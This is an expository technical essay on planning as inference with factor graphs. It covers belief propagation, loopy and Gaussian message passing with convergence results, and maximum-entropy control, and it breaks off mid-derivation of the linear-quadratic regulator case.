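# Planning as message passing on factor graphs, and what it offers distributed planning

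## Factor graphs, messages and the planning problem

A factor graph is a diagram of how a function of many variables breaks up into a product of smaller functions, each involving only a few variables. If the function is a probability distribution, a procedure called message passing can compute each variable's probabilities from small local sums, whose results travel along the edges of the diagram. Engineers used the procedure for decades before they had one name for it. Loeliger's *An Introduction to Factor Graphs* describes the Kalman filter of 1960 (which tracks a moving object from noisy measurements), the Viterbi decoder and Bayesian networks in these same terms.

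A planning problem can be solved by inference if the graph includes the actions as variables and the goals as factors. Inference then yields a probability distribution over actions, weighted towards those that lead to the goals, and the planner uses this distribution to choose what to do. Researchers call this planning as inference. A group at Eindhoven University of Technology has argued since 2023 that the approach suits machines, such as walking robots, that must plan in real time with little computing power.

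### Two ways to draw the same function

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2025), in *A Message Passing Realization of Expected Free Energy Minimization*, use a small example with four variables and four factors:

```
f(s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) = A(s₁) · B(s₁, s₂) · C(s₃) · D(s₂, s₃, s₄)
```

The older drawing style has a circle for every variable and a square for every factor. A line joins a circle to a square whenever the variable is an argument of the factor.

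```
[A]──(s₁)──[B]──(s₂)──[D]──(s₄)
                       │
                      (s₃)
                       │
                      [C]
```

In the style that David Forney introduced in 2001, the circles disappear and each variable becomes an edge:

```
[A]──s₁──[B]──s₂──[D]──s₄──
                   │
                   s₃
                   │
                  [C]
```

Here s₄ belongs to only one factor, so its edge is connected at only one end. An edge can connect at most two factors, so when a variable appears in three or more, Forney's style adds an equality node. This node is a factor that equals 1 when all its arguments agree and 0 otherwise, which lets several edges carry copies of the variable. The Eindhoven papers use Forney's style, but the choice doesn't affect the mathematics.

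### The sum-product rule

Suppose f is a probability distribution, each variable has ten possible values, and we want the probability of one particular value of s₂. The direct method adds up f over every combination of s₁, s₃ and s₄, which makes 1,000 terms. But A and B do not involve s₃ or s₄, and C and D do not involve s₁. The distributive law, ab + ac = a(b + c), therefore lets us pull the sum apart:

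```
p(s₂) = [ Σ  A(s₁) B(s₁,s₂) ]  ·  [   Σ    C(s₃) D(s₂,s₃,s₄) ]
          s₁                        s₃,s₄
```

The left bracket has 10 terms and the right one has 100. That comes to a little over 200 operations if we count additions and multiplications separately, which is consistent with the "few hundred" that Nuijten and colleagues give.

Each bracket is a function of s₂ and nothing else. It sums up everything that one side of the graph contributes to s₂, and this is what the literature calls a message. The general rule for the message that a factor g sends to one of its variables x is

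```
m(x) =     Σ       g(x, y₁, …, yₙ) · m(y₁) · … · m(yₙ)
       y₁, …, yₙ
```

where m(y₁), …, m(yₙ) are the messages that have reached g along its other edges. If the drawing has circles, each circle multiplies the messages from all its other factors and sends the product on. Multiplying all the messages that arrive at a variable, and rescaling so that the result sums to one, gives the belief for that variable. The whole procedure goes by two names, the sum-product algorithm and belief propagation.

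On a tree, meaning a graph without cycles, these beliefs are the exact probabilities. Cutting any edge in Forney's drawing divides the tree into two pieces that share only that edge's variable, so the sum over everything else splits into a product of two sums, as it did at s₂. Each piece is also a tree, so its sum can be split the same way, down to the leaves, where there is nothing left to sum. If the graph has a cycle, cutting an edge may leave its two ends connected by another route. The sum then no longer splits, and the beliefs are generally only estimates.

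A factor with k variables of n values each needs about nᵏ terms to produce a message, and one message in each direction along every edge is enough to give all the beliefs. As long as no factor is large, the total number of terms therefore grows in proportion to the number of factors. In *Toward Design of Synthetic Active Inference Agents by Mere Mortals*, De Vries (2023) extends the example to seven variables and seven factors. To get the belief for all ten values of one variable, brute force takes 10,000 terms in the small example and 10 million in the larger one, while message passing takes 1,100 and 3,000 terms, respectively.

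Computation grows linearly with the number of factors but exponentially with the factor size k, so message passing helps planning only where the problem splits into small factors.

### The best single configuration

MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the single most probable joint setting of all the variables. The distributive trick used for sums also works for maxima, because max(ab, ac) = a · max(b, c) when a is non-negative. Replacing every Σ in the message rule with a maximum gives the max-product rule. On a tree, the product of messages at a variable then gives, for each of its values, the largest product of factors among all complete configurations with that value. If there are no ties, picking the best value at every variable recovers the MAP setting.

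The most probable joint assignment can differ from the one obtained by picking the most probable value of each variable separately. Suppose a route has two turns, where left-left has probability 0.4, right-left 0.3 and right-right 0.3. The first turn is most likely right (0.6) and the second most likely left (0.7), but right-left is less probable than left-left.

In a decision problem, MAP inference has the drawback of maximising over chance events as well as actions, as if the planner could choose both. *What type of inference is planning?* (Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues, 2024) compares it with marginal inference, which sums over all the variables, and marginal MAP, which maximises over the actions and sums over the states.

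### Inference as minimisation

There is a second way to describe inference, and much of the planning literature prefers it. Let q be any candidate distribution over all the variables, which we write together as s. Its variational free energy is

```
F[q] = Σ  q(s) log( q(s) / f(s) )
       s
```

The function f equals Z times a proper distribution p, where Z is the sum of f over all configurations. F[q] then equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence from q to p, minus log Z. The divergence measures the mismatch between q and p. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same, so F is lowest exactly when q equals p. Computing F[q] requires f but not p or Z, so one can compare candidates without knowing either. If p is too hard to compute, one can search a family of simpler distributions for the one with the lowest F. When the factor graph is a tree, belief propagation finds the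 minimum.

### Decisions: MDPs, POMDPs, plans and policies

In *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1996) applied two models from operations research to the choice of actions. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the world is in some state x at each step. The decision maker sees the state and picks an action u. The next state then follows with probability p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁, uₜ), and a reward function R scores each step. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, called the horizon, and the aim is to maximize the expected total reward.

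In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the decision maker no longer sees the state x. It gets an observation y, which depends on the state through p(yₜ | xₜ), and has to keep a probability distribution over the states it might be in. As *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) explains, this distribution summarises the whole history of actions and observations, so a POMDP amounts to an MDP whose "states" are distributions. One reason POMDPs are much harder than MDPs is that there are infinitely many such distributions. POMDP researchers also call this distribution a belief, which is consistent with the message-passing term because the sum-product rule, applied to the chain of past steps, gives the same distribution at the current state.

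A plan is a sequence of actions, (u₁, u₂, …), fixed in advance. A policy is a rule that gives the action for each state, or in a POMDP for each belief. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) describes a case in which this difference affects the outcome. A first action leads by chance to one of two intermediate states, each of which requires a different second action. If the two states are equally likely and a wrong second action means failure, every plan that begins this way fails half the time, while a policy that observes the state before choosing the second action always succeeds. If another first action works 60% of the time, a planner that compares plans will wrongly prefer it. Replanning after the first step does not help, because the planner has already taken the wrong first action. *A Unified View of Algorithms for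 Path Planning Using Probabilistic Inference* (Palmieri, Pattipati and colleagues, 2021) lists finding the best action sequence and finding the best policy as separate problems on the same graph.

The distinction matters much less when transitions are deterministic, at least when the state is visible, because a policy then has nothing to react to.

### A decision problem as a factor graph

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, build their planning model from factors for transitions, observations, actions and goals. With two steps to go, and circles for the variables, it looks like this:

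```
               [prior] [goal] [prior] [goal]
                  │      │       │      │
                 (u₁)    │      (u₂)    │
                  │      │       │      │
[start]──(x₀)──[trans]──(x₁)──[trans]──(x₂)
                         │              │
                       [obs]          [obs]
                         │              │
                        (y₁)           (y₂)
```

The start factor holds the planner's belief about the current state. The transition and observation factors are the probabilities from the POMDP, and the prior on each action rules out or discourages some options. A goal factor, p̂(x), is large for desirable states and small for the rest. A common choice is to make it proportional to exp(R(x)), which gives more weight to states with higher reward R(x). An obstacle is a state where the factor is zero.

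Suppose the planner knows x₁ and has one move left. Action a reaches the target with probability 0.8 and action b with probability 0.3. The goal factor is 0.9 at the target and 0.1 elsewhere. The message that the transition factor sends to u₂ is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 for a, and 0.34 for b. With equal priors, the belief is about 0.69 for a and 0.31 for b. With more steps, the influence of a distant goal travels back through each transition factor to the first action.

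The observation factors have no effect on this calculation. Since y₁ and y₂ have not yet been observed, the message from each observation factor is the sum of p(y | x) over all y, which is 1 for every state. Ordinary message passing on this graph therefore gives a planner no reason to gather information before committing to an action. Any preference for gathering information has to come from added factors or terms.

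The graph as drawn is a tree. An unknown parameter θ, such as the position of a locked door, would create loops if it entered several transition or observation factors.

### Scalable, interruptible, fully distributed

In April 2025 de Vries, Nuijten and colleagues, in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, proved a theorem that brings the value of information into such a graph. They concluded that treating all inference, including policy selection, as message passing "supports scalable, interruptible, and fully distributed planning". (Their "policy" is a sequence of actions, so it is a plan in the sense used above.) The theorem establishes none of these three properties, and the paper calls its results conceptual and reports no simulations. The 2026 paper by Nuijten and colleagues, a reworked version under the same title, reports experiments, but they minimise free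 energy by gradient descent. Its conclusion argues for scalability, does not repeat the claims that planning is interruptible and fully distributed, and leaves message passing on factor graphs to future work.

That makes it worth fixing what each word would have to mean for evidence to count against it.

Planning is scalable if the computation needed to reach a policy of a given quality grows slowly, ideally in proportion, as the horizon lengthens and as state components and decision makers are added. Long horizons are the easiest of these to handle. With four actions there are about a trillion plans of twenty steps, but the graph for twenty steps has only twenty transition factors. Dynamic programming, the textbook method for MDPs, also avoids enumerating plans by working back one step at a time. Large states are harder. A state with ten components of ten values each has ten billion possible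 values, so a transition table would have 10^20 entries, too many for any computer to sum over. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues give each component its own variable, which keeps the factors small but puts cycles in the graph. On problems of this kind, the planner settles for approximate beliefs because exact ones would take too much computation.

De Vries and colleagues use "interruptible" to mean "capable of producing a valid approximate result at any time". (AI safety researchers also use the word for a system that accepts being switched off.) De Vries argued in 2023 that message passing consists of many small updates, so stopping early loses little and only trades accuracy for time. This seems right about validity but less clearly right about usefulness. Suppose a chain has a goal only at the last step, and all messages start as constants. The belief over the first action is identical to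 its prior until the goal's influence has passed back through every transition. Stopping before then gives a valid distribution that reflects no planning. The definition therefore needs the stronger word "usable", and the way to test for it is to stop the planner at many different moments and measure how good its chosen action is at each.

Fully distributed is the strictest of the three. It requires that no processor holds the whole model or schedules the others, and that each exchanges messages only with its neighbours. A graphics card that computes a thousand messages at once does not qualify, because it keeps the entire graph in one memory. De Vries proposes "reactive" message passing, which needs no schedule because each factor recomputes its messages whenever an incoming one changes. He expects such a system to keep running when a node fails, with results that may be better or worse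 than before, but it is not necessarily fully distributed, since it can run on a single laptop. A proper test would put the factors on separate machines with no common clock, delay or drop some messages, switch a machine off, and check whether the remaining ones still settle on good actions.

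## What messages compute when the graph has loops, 1988–2006

A planning graph usually gets cycles once its state is split into parts. Suppose two robots, A and B, plan over three steps and must not collide. With the actions left out, their graph is

```
(A₁)──[trans]──(A₂)──[trans]──(A₃)
  │              │              │
[apart]        [apart]        [apart]
  │              │              │
(B₁)──[trans]──(B₂)──[trans]──(B₃)
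```

The positions A₁, A₂, B₂ and B₁ form a closed loop. *DD-GBP* (Jin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of this kind to plan for several robot arms. Each arm's own part of the graph is a tree, and only the links between arms close loops. Planning for a single robot can produce the same kind of loop if components of its state affect each other, such as its position and whether a door is open.

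### What exact inference costs

Exact inference is still possible on such a graph. Summing out a variable means multiplying all the factors that contain it and adding up over its values, which leaves a new factor over its neighbours. Summing out A₁, for example, leaves a factor that joins A₂ and B₁. On a tree of pairwise factors, we can start from the leaves and never create a factor with more than one variable. With cycles, some new factors contain more variables. A graph's treewidth is the number of variables in the largest new factor, using the summation order that makes this number smallest.

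If every variable has n values and the treewidth is w, the largest sum has about n^(w+1) terms. For ten robots in a row, each avoiding its neighbours for ten steps or more, the treewidth is ten. With ten positions per robot, the largest sum then has about 10^11 terms. This is far fewer than the 10^20 entries in a transition table for the joint state, but each extra robot still multiplies the work by ten.

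Exact inference takes much less computation when the variables are Gaussian. Malioutov, Johnson and Willsky (2006), in *Walk-Sums and Belief Propagation in Gaussian Graphical Models*, say that the computation grows as the cube of the number of variables, since the exact solution amounts to inverting a matrix. Message passing is therefore useful in Gaussian models mainly when the problem is very large or when no single computer has the whole matrix.

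### Running the rules anyway

The message rules refer only to a node's neighbours, so we can also apply them to a graph with cycles, repeating until the messages stop changing. This is called loopy belief propagation. Judea Pearl, who introduced belief propagation for trees in the 1980s, discussed the idea in his 1988 book. Murphy, Weiss and Jordan (1999), in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference*, quote his warning that "messages may circulate indefinitely around the loops". Pearl also expected that even if the messages settled, the beliefs would not be the true probabilities. He still recommended the method as an approximation, and set an exercise on how good the approximation was.

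The strongest evidence for loopy belief propagation came from communications. Turbo codes, published in 1993, are error-correcting codes that come close to the theoretical limit on reliable transmission. Researchers later showed that their decoder is the same algorithm. To test whether codes were a special case, Murphy and colleagues compared loopy beliefs with exact ones on four other networks.

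The messages converged in three of the four networks: a layered network like those used in image analysis, a small random network of diseases and symptoms, and ALARM, which medical experts built for monitoring intensive-care patients. Convergence took about 10, 9 and 15 rounds on average, respectively, and the beliefs were close to the exact ones. The fourth network was QMR-DT, a diagnostic network with about 600 diseases and 4,000 findings. Exact answers were available for four patient cases, and the messages converged in none of them. Nearly every belief alternated between two quite different values.

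QMR-DT's size did not cause its oscillation. Most diseases in the network have a prior probability of around one in a thousand. When Murphy and colleagues replaced these priors with random numbers between 0 and 1, all four cases converged to good answers, and when they gave the small network low priors, it began to oscillate too. They suspected that improbable evidence was the cause, since patients with many symptoms are rare under such priors. But when they gave the layered network improbable evidence, 98 of 100 runs still converged, with accurate beliefs. This is mildly encouraging for planning, where reaching the goal is often improbable under the prior on actions.

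They concluded that loopy beliefs are usually good when the messages converge, and that a few rounds are enough to tell whether they will converge. This seems a useful rule of thumb, but it was less reliable when they tried to stop the oscillations by mixing a little of each previous message into the new one. Three of the four QMR-DT cases then converged, but several of the resulting beliefs were badly wrong. Mixing does not change which sets of messages are fixed points, so in these cases the fixed points themselves were poor.

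### The Bethe free energy

*Constructing Free Energy Approximations and Generalized Belief Propagation Algorithms* (Yedidia, Freeman and Weiss, 2004) explains what a fixed point of loopy belief propagation is, using an approximation that the physicist Hans Bethe devised in 1935.

The variational free energy F[q] requires a distribution q over all the variables at once, which is too large to store. The Bethe free energy replaces q with a belief q_a for each factor a, over that factor's variables s_a, and a belief q_i for each single variable s_i:

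```
F_Bethe =  Σ   Σ  q_a(s_a) log( q_a(s_a) / f_a(s_a) )  +  Σ (d_i − 1) H[q_i]
           a  s_a                                         i
```

Here d_i is the number of factors that contain variable i, and H[q_i] is the entropy of its belief, a measure of uncertainty. The beliefs must agree locally, meaning that summing q_a over all its variables except s_i gives q_i.

The second sum corrects for double counting. Free energy contains minus the entropy of the whole system. The first sum computes this term one factor at a time, so it counts the uncertainty in a variable once for every factor that contains it. Adding (d_i − 1) H[q_i] removes the extra copies. The correction is exact on a tree. For example, if two factors share only s₂, then p(s₁, s₂, s₃) = p(s₁, s₂) p(s₂, s₃) / p(s₂), where dividing by p(s₂) makes the same correction in product form.

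The entropy of discrete variables is never negative, but the Bethe entropy can be when the graph has cycles. Yedidia and colleagues give the example of four binary variables in which every pair shares a factor that forces the two to be equal. The variables are then all 0 or all 1, and the true entropy is log 2. Each of the six pairs contributes log 2 to the Bethe entropy. Each variable is in three factors, so the correction subtracts 2 log 2 for each of the four variables. The total is 6 log 2 − 8 log 2 = −2 log 2.

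Yedidia and colleagues' main theorem is that, where all beliefs are positive, the fixed points of belief propagation are exactly the stationary points of the Bethe free energy. A stationary point is one where small permitted changes make no difference to the free energy to first order. To find these points, one attaches a Lagrange multiplier to each local agreement constraint, and the multipliers are the logarithms of the messages. If every factor is strictly positive, at least one fixed point exists. This guarantee doesn't cover factors that equal zero, such as the obstacles in a planning graph, for which they offer an argument they describe as less than completely rigorous.

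Belief propagation does not lower the Bethe free energy at every step, and its beliefs are generally inconsistent until the messages converge. A planner interrupted before then may therefore hold inconsistent beliefs about two robots. Other researchers have built algorithms that minimise the Bethe free energy directly and always converge, but these algorithms are somewhat slower.

Even when belief propagation converges, its beliefs may not be consistent with any joint distribution. For example, three robots each choose left or right. One factor favours, by four to one, robots 1 and 2 making the same choice. A second does the same for robots 1 and 3, and a third favours, by the same ratio, robots 2 and 3 making different choices. Belief propagation converges to a probability of 0.8 that each preference is satisfied. No joint distribution can match all three beliefs, because robots 2 and 3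 can differ only if one of them differs from robot 1, and the first two beliefs allow that at most 40% of the time. The exact probability is about 0.65 for each preference.

Belief propagation can also have several fixed points on the same graph. Suppose four robots each choose left or right, and every pair prefers to match. By symmetry, each robot's exact probability of going left is one half. If the factors weight a match no more than three times as heavily as a mismatch, belief propagation finds this answer. Above that ratio, the fixed point at one half becomes unstable and two new ones appear, one with all the robots leaning left and one with all of them leaning right. The new fixed points give the wrong probabilities, but a shared lean is arguably more useful as a plan than having each robot choose at random.

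One remedy is to pass messages between groups of variables, which Yedidia and colleagues call generalized belief propagation. They found that with well-chosen groups it could be much more accurate than ordinary belief propagation for little extra computation, but they left open how best to choose the groups.

### Gaussian messages

Most robot planners of this kind use continuous positions and Gaussian belief propagation (GBP). Every message is then a Gaussian in information form, with a precision Λ (the inverse of the variance or covariance matrix) and an information vector η = Λμ, where μ is the mean. Multiplying two Gaussians in this form only requires adding their Λ's and η's.

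Consider a factor that joins x to some other variables w. Its precision matrix has blocks Λxx, Λxw, Λwx and Λww, and its information vector has parts ηx and ηw. Let Λin and ηin be what the variables w have sent to the factor. The rules are

```
variable → factor:   add up Λ and η from the variable's other factors

factor → x:          Λ = Λxx − Λxw (Λww + Λin)⁻¹ Λwx
                     η = ηx  − Λxw (Λww + Λin)⁻¹ (ηw + ηin)

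belief at x:         add up Λ and η from all factors
                     mean = Λ⁻¹η,  variance = Λ⁻¹
```

These are the sum-product rules with integrals in place of sums. The factor's rule is also one step of solving linear equations by elimination, in which we solve for w and substitute the result into the equation for x. The mean of a Gaussian is its most probable point, so the same messages solve the MAP problem. Real collision factors are not Gaussian, so robot planners replace them with linear approximations around the current trajectory.

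### Three robots in a ring

The smallest graph with a cycle of this kind has three robots, each coupled to the other two. Let xᵢ be how far robot i moves to the right of its preferred path, with negative values for the left. Each robot has a factor with precision 1 that keeps it near its path, and each pair has a factor exp(−r xᵢxⱼ). The joint precision matrix is

```
     ⎡ 1  r  r ⎤
J =  ⎢ r  1  r ⎥
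     ⎣ r  r  1 ⎦
```

If r is positive, the variables in each pair tend to move in opposite directions, and if r is negative, in the same direction. The eigenvalues of J are 1 + 2r and 1 − r. Both must be positive for J to define a Gaussian, so the problem is well posed for r between −0.5 and 1.

A pair factor has zeros on the diagonal of its own precision matrix and r off it. Suppose a robot has received a message with precision m from one neighbour. Together with its own factor, this makes the precision 1 + m, so the message to the other neighbour has precision 0 − r(1 + m)⁻¹r. By symmetry all the messages are equal, and a fixed point must satisfy

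```
m = −r² / (1 + m),    or    m² + m + r² = 0
```

This equation has a real solution only if |r| is at most 0.5.

At r = 0.4, the message precisions start at zero and converge to −0.2 through −0.160, −0.190, −0.198 and so on. Each robot receives two such messages, so its belief has precision 1 − 2(0.2) = 0.6 and variance 1.67. Inverting J gives the true variance, (1 + r) / ((1 − r)(1 + 2r)), which is 1.30.

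| r | True variance | GBP variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.30 | 1.67 |
| −0.4 | 2.14 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | no fixed point |

The message precisions depend only on r², so GBP computes the same precisions whether the robots are meant to move together or apart. It overstates the uncertainty in one case and understates it in the other. At r = 0.6, the second round gives a belief precision of −0.125, which would mean a negative variance, even though the problem itself is well posed.

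The means are much more accurate. If something pushes robot 1 to the right, so that the joint information vector is (1, 0, 0), the exact means at r = 0.4 are 1.30 for robot 1 and −0.37 for each of the others, and GBP converges to these values.

### Why the means are right and the variances wrong

In *Correctness of belief propagation in Gaussian graphical models of arbitrary topology* (1999), Weiss and Freeman proved that at any fixed point of Gaussian belief propagation (GBP), on any graph, the means are exact but the variances generally are not.

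Their proof unwraps the graph into a tree. Robot 1 is the root, its neighbours form the first level, and each neighbour's other neighbours form the next. The tree continues this way, with one level for each round of messages, and robots appear in it repeatedly as copies. After t rounds, the belief at robot 1 is the exact answer for the root of this tree. For the ring, the tree is a line of robots, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3 and so on, that gets longer at both ends with each round.

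The true means solve a set of linear equations, one per robot, each involving only that robot and its neighbours. Every robot inside the tree has copies of the right neighbours, so copies of the true means satisfy the equations there. Only the robots at the ends of the tree lack neighbours, and at a fixed point the messages make up for the missing ones. This argument does not extend to variances, because a robot's variance on a long line differs from its variance in a ring of three.

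The line also explains the threshold at 0.5. When r is positive, each pair of neighbors is rewarded for moving in opposite directions. Robots on a line can all do this by alternating left and right, and once r exceeds 0.5 the reward for alternating outweighs the penalty for leaving the preferred paths. Larger movements are then always more probable, so there is no valid distribution. Three robots in a ring cannot alternate, so the real problem stays well posed up to r = 1.

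Weiss and Freeman tested the theory on a 25 × 25 grid in which only a fifth of the points had observations. The means matched the exact ones to machine precision, and were essentially right after five rounds, much sooner than with a standard iterative solver. The variances were too small, with a median error of 0.018 against an average true variance of 0.32. This is good news for a planner that only follows the mean trajectory, but a planner that uses the variances to set safety margins or decide where more information is worth having has no guarantee that they are accurate.

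The theorem describes fixed points and leaves open when GBP reaches one. Malioutov and colleagues gave the most useful condition. Scale the variables so that J has ones on its diagonal, and write J = I − R. The covariance matrix is then

```
J⁻¹ = I + R + R² + R³ + …
```

whenever the series converges. Each entry of Rᵏ is a sum over walks of k steps through the graph, where the weight of a walk is the product of the entries of R along it. In the ring every step has weight −r. A model is walk-summable if the sum converges even after every weight is replaced by its absolute value, which happens when the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of absolute values is below 1. For the ring that eigenvalue is 2|r|, which gives |r| < 0.5 again.

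GBP converges in every walk-summable model. Its means include all the walks they should, but its variances include only the walks that return to their starting point by retracing their steps, such as 1–2–1. They omit walks that go round a cycle, such as 1–2–3–1, which has weight −r³. With r = −0.4, all the omitted walks have positive weight, so the GBP variance is too small. With r = 0.4, the shortest omitted walks have negative weight, and the variance is too large.

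Walk-summable models are a broad class that includes all trees and every valid model whose couplings do not conflict around any cycle. In the ring with negative r, for example, GBP works whenever the problem is well posed. The class also includes every diagonally dominant model, meaning one in which each variable's own precision exceeds the sum of the sizes of its couplings. *On Convergence Rate of the Gaussian Belief Propagation Algorithm for Markov Networks* (2019) states that a model is walk-summable if and only if some rescaling of the variables makes it diagonally dominant. For robot teams, this means that a strong pull towards each robot's own path makes convergence easier, while strong and conflicting couplings between robots make it harder.

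Walk-summability is sufficient for convergence but not always necessary. Malioutov and colleagues studied four variables in a ring with one diagonal link, where one of the five couplings has the opposite sign from the rest. The model is valid up to a coupling strength of 0.5 and walk-summable up to 0.3904. GBP converges only slightly further, up to about 0.3987. Close to that limit, the number of rounds and the error in the variances grow very quickly.

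### Damping and the order of messages

Damping replaces each new message with a weighted average of that message and the previous one. It helps when a fixed point exists but the updates overshoot it. In the four-variable example, the precisions converge but the means slowly diverge for a narrow range of couplings. Giving the new message a weight of 0.9 and the old one 0.1 makes the means converge too. In the experiments of Malioutov and colleagues, enough damping always made the means converge if the variances converged, but damping the precisions did not affect whether the variances converged.

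Damping cannot make the messages converge on the ring at r = 0.6, because no fixed point exists. Merging robots 2 and 3 into one two-dimensional variable would turn the graph into a tree and give exact answers, but one processor would have to hold the models of both robots.

The rules also don't specify the order in which messages are sent. In a synchronous schedule, all messages change at once in rounds. On a tree, sweeping from the leaves to a root and back takes less computation. A graph with cycles has no natural last message, and some updates matter much more than others. Residual scheduling, which Elidan, McGraw and Koller proposed in 2006, always sends the message that would change most from its previous value. This concentrates computation on the parts of the graph where messages are still changing.

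Strict residual scheduling needs a central queue, because finding the largest change requires a comparison across the whole graph. It therefore does not meet the earlier definition of fully distributed planning. A local substitute is for each node to send a message only when that message has changed by more than some threshold.

In walk-summable models, the order of updates affects only the speed of convergence. *Orbit-Product Representation and Correction of Gaussian Belief Propagation* (2009) notes that GBP then converges to the same solution whatever the order. This is probably the best theoretical support for distributed planning from this period, since robots that update at different rates will still eventually agree. The result assumes that every message continues to be updated, so it does not cover a robot that drops out permanently. For discrete choices with several fixed points,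 there is no such guarantee, and the order may determine which fixed point the team reaches.

### Convergence results from 2026

Watanabe (2026), in *Gaussian Belief Propagation and Periodic Jacobi Matrices on Trees*, studies GBP beyond walk-summability by lowering the precision of every variable while keeping the couplings fixed. On a graph with a single cycle, such as the ring, walk-summability and the fixed points disappear at the same point. With two or more independent cycles, walk-summability fails first, and GBP then has at least two fixed points with valid local beliefs until the fixed points disappear. If the overall model is still valid in that range, Weiss and Freeman's theorem gives these fixed points the same means, so they differ only in their variances.

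*Hierarchy-GBP* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for convergence, but only for its own variant of GBP, which adds abstraction and recovery steps to speed up inference. Each cycle of the algorithm eventually multiplies the remaining error by a fixed matrix. The method reaches the MAP solution from every admissible starting point exactly when all the matrix's eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. The matrix describes the whole graph, so robots that know only their neighbours could not easily check the condition.

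*Belief Propagation Converges to Gaussian Distributions in Sparsely-Connected Factor Graphs* (2026) argues that, under certain assumptions, messages approach Gaussians even when the model is not Gaussian, which would help to explain why GBP works on sparse robotics problems. It also notes that convergence guarantees for general graphs still depend on strong assumptions, such as Gaussian variables or diagonal dominance. Planning graphs with discrete choices and hard obstacles satisfy neither, and terms that reward a planner for gathering information make them differ even more from the models these guarantees cover.

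## Choosing actions by inference, 2003–2018

The planning graph described earlier developed over about fifteen years. Most of the work from this period treats the whole state as a single variable, so the graph is a chain and message passing on it is exact. When one of these planners chooses badly, the cause is therefore how the inference problem was posed, not error from loops in the graph.

### Conditioning on the goal

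Attias (2003), in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, treated actions as hidden variables, each with its own prior. He assumed that the agent would reach the goal state within a set number of steps, and computed the probability of each action under that assumption. Toussaint, in *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior*, compares this with sensor processing, where inference runs from observations to states. In planning, the goal takes the place of the observation.

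If the only goal factor is at step T, the messages that travel back along the chain are

```
m_T(x) = 1 if x is the goal, 0 otherwise

m_t(x) = Σ p(u) Σ p(x' | x, u) m_{t+1}(x')
         u      x'
```

where x' is the next state. The message m_t(x) is the probability of reaching the goal from x if the planner draws all its remaining actions from the prior. That condition can mislead it. Suppose the first action leads to one of two rooms. In room A, one of ten buttons always opens the exit. In room B, every button opens it half the time. The best policy is to enter A and press the right button, which never fails. Under a uniform prior, however, the message is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the planner enters B with probability 0.83.

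Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, raised two other objections to Attias's method. The user has to fix the number of steps in advance, and the most probable action sequence does not in general maximise expected reward.

### Fitting a policy by expectation maximisation

Toussaint and Storkey made the policy π(u | x) a parameter of the model and looked for the value that makes success most probable. Success is a binary variable r. The probability that r = 1 in a given state is the reward there, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The number of steps T is also random, with probability (1 − γ)γᵀ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each run pays a reward only at its last step. The probability of success is then

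```
P(r = 1) =  Σ (1 − γ) γᵀ E[reward at step T]
            T

         = (1 − γ) × expected discounted reward
```

so the policy that maximises it is also the optimal policy of the MDP.

They found this policy with expectation maximisation, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables. One step holds the policy fixed and passes messages forwards and backwards to compute the probability of each action in each state, given success. The other step updates the policy, either to these probabilities or, more greedily, to the action with the best chance of success in each state. This solves the two-room problem. After the first round, the policy for room A is to press the right button, so in the second round the message for A is 1 and the greedy update sets the policy to enter A.

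With exact messages and the greedy update, the method is equivalent to policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Inference therefore doesn't find better policies here, but in a 100 × 100 maze where each move had a 20% chance of a random outcome, it needed far fewer evaluations of the transition model than policy iteration or value iteration. The algorithm used the messages to skip states that the planner could not visit on its way from start to goal in the time available. Toussaint and Storkey warn against making too much of this reduction, since one could add a similar forward pass to the other two methods.

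Approximate inference gives a different algorithm. In a continuous problem with Gaussian messages, the noise was set to grow with the size of the action. The resulting policy took a large action first and then smaller, more precise ones, much as a golfer does.

### The backward message as a value function

Expectation maximisation needs many sweeps through the graph. A second line of work gets a policy from a single backward sweep by using exponentiated rewards as factors. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives what has become the standard account. He attaches a binary "optimality variable" O to each step, with

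```
p(O = 1 | x, u) = exp(R(x, u))
```

This is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero. Subtracting the largest reward from all of them ensures this. An equivalent method leaves out the optimality variables and uses exp(R) directly as a factor. Setting every O to 1 gives each trajectory a probability proportional to its probability under the dynamics times the exponential of its total reward.

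With a uniform action prior, and leaving out constants, the backward messages are

```
m(x, u) = exp(R(x, u)) Σ p(x' | x, u) m(x')
                       x'

m(x)    = Σ m(x, u)
          u
```

and the policy is π(u | x) = m(x, u) / m(x). Everything that the planner needs to know about the future is in m(x). In classical control a value function does this job, and taking logarithms shows how close the two are. Write V(x) = log m(x) and Q(x, u) = log m(x, u). If the dynamics are deterministic, the sum over next states has one term, and

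```
Q(x, u) = R(x, u) + V(x')

V(x)    = log Σ exp Q(x, u)
              u
```

The first line is the Bellman equation of dynamic programming, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. In the second line, the message takes a soft maximum over Q, whereas dynamic programming would take the largest Q. The two are close when the best action's Q is much larger than the others. For two actions with Q equal to 10 and 5, V is 10.007.

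Levine shows that, for deterministic dynamics, this policy maximises expected reward plus its own entropy in each state it visits. The entropy term favours policies that spread probability over several actions. Researchers call this maximum entropy control.

### Linear dynamics and quadratic costs

The correspondence is even closer for the linear-quadratic regulator, the best-known problem in classical control. The dynamics are x' = Ax + Bu, and the cost of each step is ½xᵀCx + ½uᵀDu. The reward is minus the cost, so the exponential of the reward is a product of two Gaussian factors, one on the state with precision C and one on the action with precision D.

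Suppose the message that reaches x' from the future, including the cost of x' itself, has precision Λ'. Replacing x' by Ax + Bu and adding the action's factor gives a Gaussian in x and u, with exponent −½ times

```
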